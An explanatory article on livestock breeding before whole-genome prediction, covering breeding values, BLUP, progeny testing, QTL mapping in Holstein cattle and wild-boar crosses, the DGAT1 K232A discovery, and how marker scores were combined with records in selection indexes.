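# Marker-assisted selection in livestock before whole-genome prediction

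## How livestock were bred before DNA markers, and what markers promised

In marker-assisted selection, a livestock breeder chooses parents partly by their DNA at a few known places in the genome. Geneticists were considering using individual genes to improve livestock by the 1960s, and from about 1990 researchers put a large effort into finding useful places in the genome, mostly for milk, growth and meat. The approach became less prominent after 2009. In that year, dairy cattle in the United States got their first published values from genomic prediction, which uses markers across the whole genome at once (Gholami, Wimmer and colleagues, 2021, *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*).

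Marker-assisted selection had to improve on breeding methods that already worked well without DNA markers. The average US Holstein cow gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, a rise of 79%, or about 125 kg a year. Most of this rise must be genetic rather than the result of better feed and housing. From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected and another under selection for milk, with the same management for both. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that the unselected line's yield stayed the same while the selected line's kept pace with the national average. The gain in milk was partly at the expense of fertility, as a cow in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than a cow in 1964.

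### Phenotype, heritability and breeding value

An animal's phenotype is any characteristic that can be measured, such as its milk yield or the thickness of its back fat. Most of the phenotypes that farmers earn money from are polygenic traits, meaning that many genes influence them, most with small effects. Dekkers (2012), in *Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding*, puts the number at more than a hundred genes and perhaps thousands, with feed, weather and management also affecting the trait. For most of the twentieth century nobody knew which genes these were. Quantitative geneticists instead studied how much animals vary and how closely relatives resemble each other, an approach that Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, describes as working at the level of the "black box".

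The central quantity is the breeding value, the part of an animal's genetic merit that it passes on. It is the sum of the average effects of all the alleles (alternative versions of a gene) that the animal carries, measured as a deviation from the population mean. Because a parent passes half of its genes to each offspring, its breeding value is also twice the amount by which its offspring with ordinary mates differ from the average. A bull with a breeding value of +600 kg of milk has daughters that average 300 kg more than other cows.

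Heritability, written h², is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of phenotypes. For milk yield in the first lactation, *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits of Holstein dairy cattle* gives 0.28 in Korean Holsteins. This figure describes differences within one population, not the share of any single cow's milk that is genetic. It determines how much weight a breeder should give one record. If a cow gives 1,000 kg more than her herdmates, and nothing else is known about her, the best estimate of her breeding value is 0.28 × 1,000, or +280 kg. The remaining 720 kg is most likely due to luck, care, or gene combinations that she will not pass on intact.

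### From records to an estimated breeding value

Real herds are messier than that. Cows differ in age, farm and season, some have five lactations on record and some have none, and most have relatives scattered over hundreds of other farms. The American geneticist Charles Henderson worked out how to use all of it together. The method is best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP, and it starts from a simple model of each record:

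record = herd, year and other shared conditions + the animal's breeding value + everything else

The analyst writes one such line for every record and then solves for all the conditions and breeding values at once. The records alone are not enough for this, because there are often more animals than records. BLUP also uses the pedigree to set how similar any two animals' breeding values should be, given that a parent and its offspring share half their genes and half-sisters share a quarter. It pulls every estimate towards what the pedigree predicts, more strongly when the animal has fewer records or the trait is less heritable. A good record therefore raises the estimate for the cow that made it and, by smaller amounts, for her sire, her sisters and her unborn calves. Because the conditions are estimated at the same time, a bull's estimate does not rise merely because his daughters were on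 well-run farms.

According to the University of Guelph's *Charles Roy Henderson*, Henderson's sire evaluations had been in use since 1953, beginning with a simpler comparison of cows with their herdmates. BLUP followed in the mid-1970s, once computers could solve its equations. It is "best" only if the heritability and other inputs are about right. Hill adds that the data must include all the information on which anyone has selected, a condition breeders rarely meet in full.

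### Why full siblings differ

A newborn calf has no records. Its estimated breeding value is then just the average of its parents' estimates, which breeders call the parent average, and two full brothers get exactly the same number. Their true breeding values are not the same. Each parent carries two copies of every chromosome and passes on a random mixture of them, so that

breeding value = ½ sire's breeding value + ½ dam's breeding value + Mendelian sampling term

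where the last term is the luck of the draw, zero on average but rarely zero for any one calf. Its size is considerable. As *Mendelian sampling covariability of marker effects and genetic values* sets out, each parent that is not inbred contributes a quarter of the additive genetic variance (the variance of breeding values) to the differences among full siblings, so the two together contribute half. Take a population in which breeding values for milk have a standard deviation of 600 kg. Half the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 424 kg, and a pair of full brothers can easily differ by that much.

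This limits how accurately a pedigree can predict an animal's breeding value. Breeders judge an estimate by its accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true breeding values, or by its reliability, which is the square of the accuracy. Even if breeders knew both parents' breeding values perfectly, the parent average would account for only half the variance in breeding value among calves in an unselected population, giving a reliability of 0.5 and an accuracy of about 0.71. Full brothers have the same parent average, so only measurements on the brothers themselves or their offspring could show which had inherited the better sample of their parents' genes.

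### Waiting for the daughters

Bulls give no milk, so artificial insemination companies tested them through their daughters, a procedure known as progeny testing. Schaeffer (2006), in *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle*, gives the timetable for Canadian Holsteins. The company has elite cows inseminated in month 0 and buys the bull calves born in month 9. In month 21 it begins test matings, 500 to 800 for each young bull, to get about 100 daughters with records. The daughters are born in month 30, become pregnant in month 45, calve in month 54 and finish their first lactation in month 64, when the company decides whether to keep or cull the bull. Testing one bull cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars. With 500 bulls tested a year and 20 returned to service, the cost was 1.25 million dollars for each bull returned.

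Progeny testing was expensive, but it estimated a bull's breeding value accurately. If the daughters share nothing but their sire, the reliability of his estimate is n / (n + k), where n is the number of daughters with one record each and k = (4 − h²) / h². Accuracy is the square root of reliability. At a heritability of 0.28, k is about 13, so one daughter gives an accuracy of 0.26, 57 daughters give 0.9, and 100 give 0.94. Schaeffer more cautiously assumes an accuracy of 0.75 for a bull's first result, rising to 0.99 for the older bulls that sire the next generation of bulls.

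How much progress does all this make in a year? In its basic form the breeder's equation is a statement about one generation: the response equals h² times the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents' phenotypes exceed the average. Breeders who select on estimated breeding values, with generations of different length, use a version that gives gain per year:

yearly gain = i × r × σ / L

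Here i is the selection intensity, or how far the average of the chosen animals exceeds the population average, measured in standard deviations of the selection criterion (choosing the best 5% gives 2.06); r is the accuracy; σ is the standard deviation of true breeding values; and L is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. A simplified dairy scheme might have i = 2.0, r = 0.9, σ = 600 kg and L = 7 years, roughly the interval for US Holstein sires before genomic prediction. The gain per generation is then 2.0 × 0.9 × 600 = 1,080 kg, and dividing by 7 gives about 154 kg a year.

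That example treats all parents alike, which no dairy scheme does. Breeders select bulls hard and cows hardly at all, so a fuller calculation adds up i × r over four kinds of parent and divides by the sum of their intervals. The manuscript of Schaeffer's paper uses these values:

| | Sires of bulls | Sires of cows | Dams of bulls | Dams of cows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 5% | 20% | 2% | 85% | |
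| i | 2.06 | 1.40 | 2.42 | 0.27 | |
| r | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| i × r | 2.04 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.14 | 4.68 |
| L (years) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 24 |

The result is 4.68 / 24, or 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year, which is 117 kg at σ = 600 kg. With stricter selection of sires and somewhat shorter intervals, Schaeffer gets 0.263, or 158 kg. Both are close to the 125 kg a year that US Holsteins gained over four decades, but the comparison is rough because 600 kg is a round figure and real breeders were selecting for more than milk.

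The problem term in the equation was the long interval, which breeders accepted to get accuracies close to the maximum of 1 for the best proven bulls. A company could have selected bulls at one year old on their parent average, but this would have left the differences within families to chance, because breeders had no way to estimate the Mendelian sampling term at birth.

### Very many small effects, or a few large ones

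BLUP needs no knowledge of individual genes because it assumes that many genes each have a small effect on a trait. This assumption goes back to the British statistician Fisher (1919), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, a paper submitted in 1918 and usually dated to that year. Fisher showed that if many inherited factors each add a little to a trait such as height, and the environment adds the rest, ordinary Mendelian inheritance produces the smooth variation and family resemblances that people observe. Researchers could therefore estimate genetic variance from relatives without locating any genes.

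The infinitesimal model takes this idea to its limit by assuming infinitely many unlinked genes, each with an infinitely small additive effect. Under the model, as Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2022) state it in *The infinitesimal model with dominance*, the genetic values of offspring within a family follow a normal distribution around the parents' average, and the spread of that distribution does not depend on how good the parents are. Inbreeding reduces the spread, but selection by itself does not, because it changes the frequency of each allele by a negligible amount. A breeder can therefore use a heritability measured at the start to predict gains for generations.

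The model assumes infinitely many genes, but a real genome has a finite number, M. Barton and colleagues find that the resulting error grows by on the order of 1/√M each generation, so the approximation should hold for roughly √M generations, or about a hundred if there are 10,000 genes, provided inbreeding is mild and no animal is too extreme. They also show that an animal's phenotype gives almost no information about which alleles it carries at any one locus, because so many combinations produce the same total. If the model were close to the truth, breeders would gain very little from searching for individual genes.

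Selection records could not settle whether the infinitesimal model was close to the truth. Hill describes mouse experiments in which the model predicted the response well in one line, through a fourfold change in body fatness, and rather badly for feed intake in another. In data on responses after 50 generations, a model that included some genes of large effect fitted well, but an infinitesimal model with mutation fitted almost as well. Dekkers notes that the infinitesimal model's predictions hold up in simulation, at least in the short term, whatever the real distribution of effects. The success of BLUP was therefore weak evidence that all effects were tiny. A few genes could still have large effects, and a breeder who found them could select on them directly.

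### Markers, linkage and linkage disequilibrium

A quantitative trait locus, or QTL, is a stretch of the genome where differences between animals affect a measured trait. To find QTL, researchers needed markers, which are places in the genome where animals differ and a laboratory can read the difference, whether or not it affects a trait. They hoped to infer an animal's QTL variants from its markers, and two related facts make this inference possible.

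The first is linkage. Two places near each other on the same chromosome usually travel together from parent to offspring, and they part only when the parent's two copies of the chromosome exchange pieces between them, an event called recombination. Dekkers and van der Werf, in *Strategies, limitations and opportunities for marker-assisted selection in livestock*, explain the consequences with a marker that has versions M and m, and a QTL with versions Q and q. Let Q be the one that raises milk yield, and draw the two chromosome copies of two bulls:

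```
Bull 1:   M ----- Q          Bull 2:   M ----- q
          m ----- q                    m ----- Q
```

Suppose recombination separates the marker and the QTL in one transmission out of ten. Calves that inherit M from bull 1 also inherit Q from him nine times in ten, while calves that inherit M from bull 2 inherit q from him nine times in ten. A breeder who keeps the M calves gains in the first family and loses just as much in the second. The marker is useful in both families, but only if the breeder has first used the records of each bull's offspring to work out which arrangement that bull carries.

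Linkage disequilibrium is an association between a marker and a QTL across the whole population. If half of all chromosomes carry the marker allele M and 30% carry the favourable QTL allele Q, 15% will carry both when the two are independent. If 25% carry both, Q is on half of the M chromosomes but only a tenth of the m chromosomes, so a calf from any family is more likely to have Q if it has M. Mutation, selection, crossing between breeds and chance in small populations all create such associations, and recombination weakens them. If recombination separates the marker from the QTL in one transmission in ten, about a third of the association is left after ten generations. If it separates them in one in a hundred, about nine tenths is left. A marker that is useful across the whole population therefore has to lie close to its QTL, unless the population has had a recent cross or bottleneck.

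### Where markers had most to offer

Before DNA markers existed, Smith (1967) worked out in *Improvement of metric traits through specific genetic loci* when knowing the genes behind a trait would improve selection. The benefit depends on how much of the genetic variance the known genes explain, the heritability of the trait and the kind of selection already in place. Knowing the genes adds little where ordinary selection works well, as it does for growth in pigs, because both sexes can be weighed before they breed. It adds more for traits of low heritability, where an animal's own record is a poor guide to its breeding value. One record has an accuracy of 0.22 at a heritability of 0.05, against 0.53 at 0.28. Knowing the genes also helps more where breeders have to judge an animal by its relatives. Milk yield can be recorded only in cows, meat quality only after slaughter, and longevity only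 when most of an animal's breeding life is over. Dekkers adds disease resistance, since testing it may mean exposing valuable stock to infection. A DNA test has none of these limits, because it works on either sex from birth.

In 1967 Smith reviewed reports of genes with large effects in farm animals, found them inconsistent, and concluded that breeders could use none of them with confidence. Blood groups were among the few markers available, and chicken breeders selected on them for disease resistance. Molecular biology then made many more markers available. In *Restriction fragment length polymorphisms and genetic improvement of agricultural species*, Beckmann and Soller expected a new and abundant class of markers, which laboratories read from the lengths of DNA fragments, to fill the genetic maps of farm species in the near future. These markers had an obvious use in dairy cattle. A proven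 bull's many daughters could show which of his chromosome segments carried the better alleles, and a company could then check which segments each of his sons had inherited before spending five years and 50,000 dollars on a progeny test. This would reveal part of the Mendelian sampling term at birth. By July 1990 Goddard, in *Mapping genes for quantitative traits using linkage disequilibrium*, was considering a use beyond selection, in which markers might lead researchers to the genes themselves.

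Smith also worried about a statistical problem that more markers did not solve. Breeders would have to estimate each gene's effect from limited records, and errors in those estimates could misdirect selection badly enough to turn a gain into a loss. Smith thought such errors were most likely for traits with low heritability, the same traits for which known genes had seemed most promising.

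## How researchers mapped loci for milk, growth and meat

Geneticists began looking for QTL in livestock in the 1960s, using blood groups and protein variants as markers, but they had far too few of these to search a whole genome. Microsatellites, which are places where a short run of DNA letters repeats many times, solved that problem. The number of repeats varies so much that an animal's two copies often differ in length, which a laboratory can detect. Georges and Andersson (1996), in *Livestock Genomics Comes of Age*, counted about 1,100 mapped markers for cattle and for pigs, or one every 2.5 to 5 centimorgans (cM). Recombination separates two places one centimorgan apart on a chromosome in about one transmission in a hundred.

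With such a map, researchers could take a parent whose two copies of a chromosome segment differed, sort its offspring by the copy they inherited, and compare the average performance of the two groups. If the parent is Qq at a QTL in or near the segment, the group that mostly inherited Q should do better. They repeated the comparison along every chromosome. A QQ or qq parent shows no difference, however large the QTL's effect, so a study needs several families to have a good chance of including a Qq parent.

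### Genotyping sons instead of daughters

Dairy cattle already came in suitable families, because artificial insemination gave one bull thousands of offspring. The obvious plan, the daughter design, was to genotype a bull's daughters and compare their milk records. In *Power of Daughter and Granddaughter Designs for Determining Linkage Between Marker Loci*, Weller, Kashi and Soller (1990) proposed the granddaughter design, which meant genotyping the bull's sons instead and comparing the milk records of the sons' daughters, which did not need genotyping. Breeding companies had already paid for the progeny tests, the expensive part of the work.

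Weller and colleagues calculated the power of both designs, which is the probability of detecting a real QTL. They assumed a heritability of 0.2, a QTL effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a 1% risk of a false positive. Genotyping 400 daughters of each of 10 bulls (4,000 animals) gave a power of 0.70. Genotyping 100 sons of each of 20 bulls (2,000 animals) gave a power of 0.95 if each son had 50 daughters with records.

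By rough arithmetic, genotyping one son gives about as much statistical power as genotyping four daughters. Daughters that inherit Q from the bull outperform those that inherit q by 0.2 standard deviations, but individual records within each group vary by nearly a full standard deviation. A son that inherits Q passes it to only half of his daughters, so the daughter averages of the two groups of sons differ by just 0.1. But averages of 50 daughters vary by only about 0.24. The ratio of difference to noise therefore doubles, from 0.21 to 0.42, and the number of animals needed falls with the square of that ratio.

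Georges and Andersson put the saving at 3.5- to 4-fold for the milk data that Georges had analysed. In their more cautious summary, Weller and colleagues say the design needs half as many genotypes for equal power when heritability is 0.2 or less. The number of progeny-tested bulls in a population limited the design. In *The great-grand-daughter design*, Coppieters, Kvasz and colleagues (1999) judged that most of the collections assembled by then were too small to find QTL of moderate effect in a whole-genome scan. They proposed getting more information from the same animals by also tracing segments from grandfathers, since 904 of the 907 bulls in their Dutch data were grandsons of another bull in the study.

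### Searching between the markers

*Mapping Mendelian Factors Underlying Quantitative Traits Using RFLP Linkage Maps* (Lander and Botstein, 1989) set out to correct a defect in testing one marker at a time. If recombination separates the marker from the QTL in a fraction θ of transmissions, some offspring in each marker group carry the wrong QTL allele, and the measured difference between groups shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2θ. A small difference could therefore mean a weak QTL beside the marker or a strong one farther away. Distance also reduces statistical power, so with markers every 20 cM and a QTL midway between two of them, a study needs 49% more offspring than if the QTL were at a marker.

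Their method, interval mapping, uses the markers on both sides of a QTL at once. If the same QTL lies 10 cM from a marker on each side, an offspring that inherited both markers from the parent's Q-bearing copy has about a 99% chance of carrying Q, because losing it would take two recombinations. With only one marker, the chance would be about 91%. About one offspring in six inherits the two markers from different copies, and these offspring have a 50% chance of carrying Q.

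The analyst supposes that a QTL lies at some position, works out each offspring's probability of having Q there, and finds the effect size that makes the observed records most probable. The evidence is the LOD score:

LOD = log₁₀ (probability of the records with a QTL here / probability of the records with no QTL)

A LOD score of 3 means that the records are a thousand times more probable with the QTL than without it. The analyst calculates the score for a supposed QTL at small steps along the chromosome and takes the position with the highest score as the best estimate of its location.

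Lander and Botstein wrote for crosses between inbred lines, in which every hybrid parent has the same two versions of each chromosome. Bulls differ in the versions they carry, so Coppieters and colleagues first had to use each bull's sons to work out which marker alleles lay together on each of his two copies. At a given marker, some sons had the same two alleles as their father, and either parent could have supplied either one. The marker alone could not show which of the bull's copies these sons had inherited, so the analysis relied on markers further away and on how common each allele was among cows.

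### A threshold for the whole genome

For a single marker, a LOD threshold of 0.83 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%. But if researchers scan a genome with 159 markers at that threshold and there is no QTL, they should expect about eight false positives. As whole-genome scans became practical, *Genetic dissection of complex traits* (1995) warned that lax standards would flood the literature with false claims, while overly strict ones would cause researchers to miss real loci.

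The customary thresholds became a LOD score of 3.3 for a backcross, in which hybrids mate with one of the parental lines, and 4.3 for an intercross, in which hybrids mate with each other. *Analysis of Candidate Colitis Genes in the Gdac1 Locus*, a later mouse study, gives both figures. At 3.3, the risk of a false positive at any single point is about one in 10,000, which keeps the risk for the whole genome near 5%.

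Real families differ in size and have gaps in their marker data, so many groups calculated the significance threshold from their own data. Coppieters and colleagues randomly shuffled the bulls' performance ranks within each family a million times, which broke any link between markers and milk, and recorded the highest score on the chromosome each time. A peak in the real data counted only if it was higher than nearly all of these scores. They also corrected for the 29 chromosomes a full scan would cover and for testing the equivalent of three independent traits. With this correction, a 5% risk of a false positive across the whole experiment allows a risk of about 0.06% for each chromosome and trait.

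### Five chromosomes in Holstein bulls

Georges, Nielsen and colleagues (1995) reported the first large test of the granddaughter design in *Mapping quantitative trait loci controlling milk production by exploiting progeny testing*. They genotyped 1,518 progeny-tested bulls, the sons of 14 Holstein sires, for 159 microsatellites. The milk records came from more than 150,000 daughters, about 100 per son. The markers covered 1,645 cM, roughly two thirds of the cattle genome. Chromosomes 1, 6, 9, 10 and 20 reached a LOD score of 3 or more for milk yield or composition.

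Elite families still carried alleles with large effects on milk, although many breeders would have expected decades of hard selection to have fixed them. Georges and Andersson describe the locus on chromosome 9 as raising milk yield with little change in composition, and the one on chromosome 6 as raising yield but lowering the fat and protein in each litre. They estimated the effects at around one genetic standard deviation, but recognised that this was probably too high.

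The five loci were identified using a threshold of 3, a little looser than the customary 3.3, in a scan that covered several traits. The one on chromosome 6 had the best early support. A separate analysis in the same breed found a QTL at almost the same position with similar effects on milk. The sires of the two families shared an ancestor, two generations back for one and three for the other, so both may have inherited the same rare allele. Finnish researchers also found signs of what might be the same QTL in Ayrshires.

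### The wild boar cross

Pig researchers could breed families specifically for mapping. In 1994 Andersson, Haley and colleagues described one such family in *Genetic mapping of quantitative trait loci for growth and fatness in pigs*. They crossed two European wild boars with eight Large White sows, a fast-growing domestic breed. They then mated the hybrid offspring with one another and measured growth and fat in the 200 grandchildren, the F2 generation.

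This cross could succeed with far fewer animals than the Holstein study. At any locus where wild boars carry only q and Large Whites only Q, every hybrid is Qq, so every family can show the difference between the two alleles. A quarter of the F2 pigs are QQ and a quarter are qq, and these two groups differ by twice the effect of a single allele, whereas a Holstein bull's offspring differ only in the one allele they inherit from him.

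One region of chromosome 4 accounted for a large part of the difference between wild and domestic pigs in growth rate, fatness and the length of the small intestine. By Georges and Andersson's account, it explained up to 20% of the phenotypic variation in back fat and abdominal fat among the F2 pigs. Loci on chromosomes 4 and 13 each explained 7 to 12% of the variation in growth. Knott, Marklund and colleagues, in *Multiple marker mapping of quantitative trait loci*, later analysed 199 of the F2 animals with 240 markers on all the chromosomes except Y. Walling, Archibald and colleagues, in *Mapping of quantitative trait loci on porcine chromosome 4*, crossed two domestic breeds, Large White and Chinese Meishan, and also found evidence of QTL for growth on that chromosome. The effect was 43 g a day per allele after weaning.

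A locus that differs between wild boars and farm pigs may be of no use to breeders, because it may no longer vary among farm pigs. If every Large White is already QQ, breeders have nothing to select at that locus. In 1996 Georges and Andersson still considered it an open question whether loci found in wide crosses also caused differences within commercial herds. A scan of elite Holsteins needed many more animals, but breeders could still select on any QTL it found.

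### Why a mapped locus was still hundreds of genes wide

Even a strong peak in the LOD curve did not narrow the search to a single gene. According to *Combining mouse mammary gland gene expression and comparative mapping*, a 2007 study of milk QTL, the plausible region from linkage analysis spans tens of centimorgans, or hundreds of genes, even when the effect is fairly large and there are many markers. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If 1,645 cM is two thirds of the cattle genome, the whole genome is about 2,500 cM. With some 20,000 genes, it has about eight per centimorgan, so a 30 cM region contains about 240.

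More markers could not fix this, because researchers had too few recombinations. To decide between two positions 5 cM apart, they needed offspring whose inherited chromosome switched from one parental copy to the other between those positions. Among 100 sons of a bull, there would be about five. None of the five gave a clear answer, because a son's breeding value also depends on many other loci, so researchers could not tell from it whether he had Q.

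Traits that depend on a single gene are much easier to map. A calf either has fused toes or it does not, so each recombinant animal narrows the region with near certainty. Even so, Georges and Andersson could list the causal mutation for only five of the single-gene traits mapped in livestock by 1996. In all five cases, researchers already knew of a candidate gene in the right place, which helped them find the mutation.

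Researchers used linkage disequilibrium to draw on recombinations from earlier generations, so they could get more recombinations without breeding more animals. If many animals inherited Q from one distant ancestor, they should all have a piece of that ancestor's chromosome around it. The piece gets shorter with each generation, and the QTL has to lie within the part they all share. For the two related chromosome 6 sires, Georges and Andersson expected a shared piece of about 35 cM, which was too long to be much help. A shared piece from an ancestor 50 generations back would be about 1 cM long.

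### From chromosome 14 to a single change in DGAT1

This approach worked best for a locus that was not among the five in the 1995 scan. In 1998, researchers working on Dutch Holsteins mapped a QTL with a large effect on milk fat content to one end of chromosome 14. *Positional Candidate Cloning of a QTL in Dairy Cattle* (Grisart, Coppieters and colleagues, 2002) describes the steps from there to a gene.

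Linkage analysis had identified 13 bulls that appeared to be Qq, where Q is the allele for more fat. The group compared the markers around the Q alleles. Most Q alleles in Dutch cattle occurred with one combination of marker alleles, and many in New Zealand cattle occurred with another, while q occurred with a wide variety of combinations. The group used the shared chromosome segments to narrow the location to 3 cM. Breeding had probably made these segments easier to find, because breeders began selecting for total fat in the 1950s and artificial insemination spread the favoured chromosomes before recombination could break them up.

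Next the group assembled a set of overlapping DNA fragments covering the 3 cM region and looked for genes there, using the matching stretch of human chromosome 8, which was already well mapped, as a guide. One gene in the region, *DGAT1*, was an obvious candidate. It codes for the enzyme that carries out the last step in making triglycerides, which make up 98% of milk fat, and mice without a working copy produce no milk.

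The group sequenced *DGAT1* in bulls and offspring with known QTL alleles and found four differences. They ruled out one because the New Zealand Q chromosomes had the same version as the q chromosomes. Two others lay in parts of the gene that do not code for protein. The last, K232A, changes the enzyme. At position 232 of its 489 amino acids, the Q version has positively charged lysine (K) and the q version has uncharged alanine (A). All the other mammals the group checked have lysine at this position except a monkey, which has another positively charged amino acid. The low-fat version, with alanine, is therefore probably the newer one, although the mutation that produced it is old.

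They then tested K232A in 1,818 Dutch bulls and 529 New Zealand cows. A bull passes a given allele to half of his daughters, so the table shows twice the effect on daughters' averages to make it comparable with the effect in the cows.

| Trait | Effect of one K allele, from bulls | Effect of one K allele, from cows | Share of variance, bulls | Share of variance, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | −316 kg | −161 kg | 18% | 3% |
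| Fat | +10.5 kg | +7.5 kg | 15% | 9% |
| Protein | −5.6 kg | −2.6 kg | 8% | 1% |
| Fat content | +0.34 points | +0.42 points | 51% | 31% |
| Protein content | +0.08 points | +0.08 points | 14% | 4% |

The shares for bulls are higher partly because averaging over many daughters removes most of the effect of feed, weather and luck. The single change accounts for 64% of the genetic variance in fat content in the bulls and about 39% in the cows, far more than for any other trait. The K allele increases fat content, the ratio of fat to milk, both by adding fat and by reducing the volume of milk.

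An association alone does not prove that K232A is the cause, because a marker close to the causal mutation can show a similar one. Grisart and colleagues had other evidence from adding the *DGAT1* variants to the map, which raised the part of the LOD score due to linkage disequilibrium from 3.7 to 7.8, with its peak exactly at the gene. K232A also lay on both the Dutch and the New Zealand Q chromosomes, which otherwise looked different. Later experiments confirmed that K232A is the causal change. The gene's effect is easy to find in other herds, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *GWAS-Based Identification of New Loci for Milk Yield, Fat, and Protein*, saw it again in Holsteins.

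The discovery was worth less to breeders than one might expect from the 64% figure. Farmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand were paid for protein as well as fat, and under the selection indexes of the time, the gain in fat roughly cancelled the losses in milk and protein. This may be why both alleles were still common.

Grisart and colleagues considered *DGAT1* one of the first QTL in any outbred species to be traced to a gene. They did not expect the next ones to be as easy, because the effect of *DGAT1* was very large, a single mutation caused it, the mutation altered a protein rather than the regulation of a gene, and the gene had an obvious role in making fat. Over the next few years, researchers did find genes on two chromosomes from the 1995 scan, the growth hormone receptor on chromosome 20 and *ABCG2* on chromosome 6, but most mapped loci remained regions with many candidate genes.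 In German Fleckvieh cattle, for example, a QTL for milk, fat and protein yield on chromosome 5 covered too wide a region to identify the gene. In *Mapping of a milk production quantitative trait locus to a 1.056 Mb region*, Awad, Russ and colleagues (2011) added new families, 12 microsatellites and 240 SNPs, and narrowed the region to about a million base pairs, which they could then sequence in search of the gene.

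## How mapped loci entered selection, and the gains predicted

After Grisart and colleagues identified the K232A variant in *DGAT1*, laboratories could test bulls for it directly. For most other mapped loci, breeders had only markers in the same region. In *Commercial application of marker- and gene-assisted selection in livestock*, Dekkers (2004) sorted markers into three types by their relationship to the causal variant. A direct marker is the causal variant itself. A linkage disequilibrium (LD) marker predicts the variant across the whole population. A linkage equilibrium (LE) marker lies near the variant but predicts it only within families. The requirements below come mostly from Dekkers and van der Werf.

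| Marker | What breeders need to find it | What they need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Proof of which mutation is the cause | A DNA test of each animal |
| LD | A marker every 0.5 to 2 cM, or a good guess at the gene | A DNA test of each animal, and an association that recombination has not yet broken up |
| LE | A marker every 15 to 20 cM, and large families | DNA tests and records from each family, to learn which marker allele goes with Q |

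LE markers, the kind produced by whole-genome scans such as the 1995 Holstein study, were therefore the easiest to find but the hardest to use. Dekkers and van der Werf consider them much less attractive for breeding programmes than the other two kinds. LD markers were easier to find in livestock than in people because linkage disequilibrium extended further. Substantial disequilibrium extended over 5 cM in Dutch Holsteins, compared with less than 1 cM in most human studies. This also made it harder to find the mutation itself.

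Even for direct markers, *Implementing direct and indirect markers* advises breeders to measure each variant's effect on every commercially important trait, in each production environment, before selecting on it. The *DGAT1* allele that increases fat yield, for example, also reduces milk and protein yields.

### Weighing a marker score against the animal's own record

Mapped loci explain only part of an animal's breeding value, so a breeder who selected on them alone would neglect all the other genes. Lande and Thompson (1990), in *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits*, worked out how to combine the two sources of information. They first add up the estimated effects of the alleles an animal carries at the marked loci, which gives its marker score. The index is then

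index = b₁ × marker score + b₂ × own record

with both terms measured as deviations from the average. If h² is the heritability and ρ is the share of genetic variance that the marker score explains, the best weights are

b₁ = (1 − h²) / (1 − ρh²)  and  b₂ = h²(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρh²)

The weights add up to 1, so the index is a weighted average of the score and the record. Dekkers and Settar (2004), in *Long-term Selection with Known Quantitative Trait Loci*, rewrite it in a form that is easier to interpret:

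index = marker score + b₂ × (own record − marker score)

The index gives full weight to the effects of the alleles that the breeder can identify. The rest of the animal's record could be due to other genes or to chance, so the index multiplies it by b₂, the heritability of that remainder.

In the earlier example, a cow that gave 1,000 kg more milk than her herdmates had an estimated breeding value of +280 kg at a heritability of 0.28. If marked loci explain a quarter of the genetic variance, b₂ is about 0.23. With a marker score of +200 kg, her estimate rises to 200 + 0.23 × 800, or about +380 kg. With a score of −200 kg, it falls to about +70 kg, because most of her extra milk now appears to be due to chance.

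Lande and Thompson also derived how much faster selection on the index would be. The response, relative to selection on the animal's own record alone, is

√[ρ / h² + (1 − ρ)² / (1 − ρh²)]

The table gives the extra gain per generation that this formula predicts.

| Heritability | Markers explain 10% of genetic variance | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +68% | +136% | +220% |
| 0.28 | +9% | +22% | +44% |
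| 0.50 | +3% | +7% | +15% |

At a heritability of 0.05, markers that explain a quarter of the genetic variance would more than double the gain from selection, while at 0.50 they would add 7%. These figures quantify Smith's 1967 argument that known genes help most where ordinary selection works badly. But the figure for 0.05 overstates the benefit of markers in livestock breeding, because it assumes breeders would otherwise use only the animal's own record. Breeders using BLUP would already include the records of relatives, which matter most when heritability is low.

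The formula also assumes that the marker score has no error. Lübberstedt, Beavis and Suza, in *Marker Assisted Selection and Genomic Selection*, call the resulting problem a "catch-22". Breeders hardly need markers when records are a good guide to an animal's genes, but without such records researchers cannot map the loci well enough to use them. If a few loci explain most of the variance, they write, breeders could get around this by paying for very good records once, during mapping, and then using the markers for generations.

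Lande and Thompson expected large gains mainly after a cross between selected lines. Such a cross creates linkage disequilibrium across the whole population, so genotyping a few hundred to a few thousand individuals at a few hundred markers would be enough. They estimated marker effects by regressing the trait on many markers together, so they did not need to map QTL. Plant breeders routinely make such crosses. *Marker assisted selection for genetic improvement of animal populations* describes the approach as more relevant to them than to animal breeders, who mostly improve a breed from within and had LE markers to work with.

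### Adding QTL alleles to BLUP

A method for LE markers already existed. In 1989, Fernando and Grossman, in *Marker assisted selection using best linear unbiased prediction*, extended the BLUP model of a record by splitting the breeding value into three parts:

record = shared conditions + QTL allele from the sire + QTL allele from the dam + all other genes + everything else

The model gives every animal without known parents two alleles of its own, each with an unknown effect, instead of assuming that there are only two alleles, Q and q. BLUP estimates these effects along with the other effects in the model. This requires a measure of how likely any two animals are to carry copies of the same allele, which the markers provide.

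Suppose recombination separates the marker from the QTL in one transmission out of ten. Two half-sisters that inherited the same marker allele from their sire have an 82% chance of having also inherited the same QTL allele from him, either because neither transmission involved a recombination (0.9 × 0.9) or because both did (0.1 × 0.1). If they inherited different marker alleles, the chance is 18%. From pedigree alone, the chance would be 50% for both pairs. With these probabilities in the model, a cow's good record raises the estimates for relatives that probably share her QTL allele more than the estimates for relatives that probably do not. The analyst does not have to decide in advance which marker allele is linked to the better QTL allele in each family.

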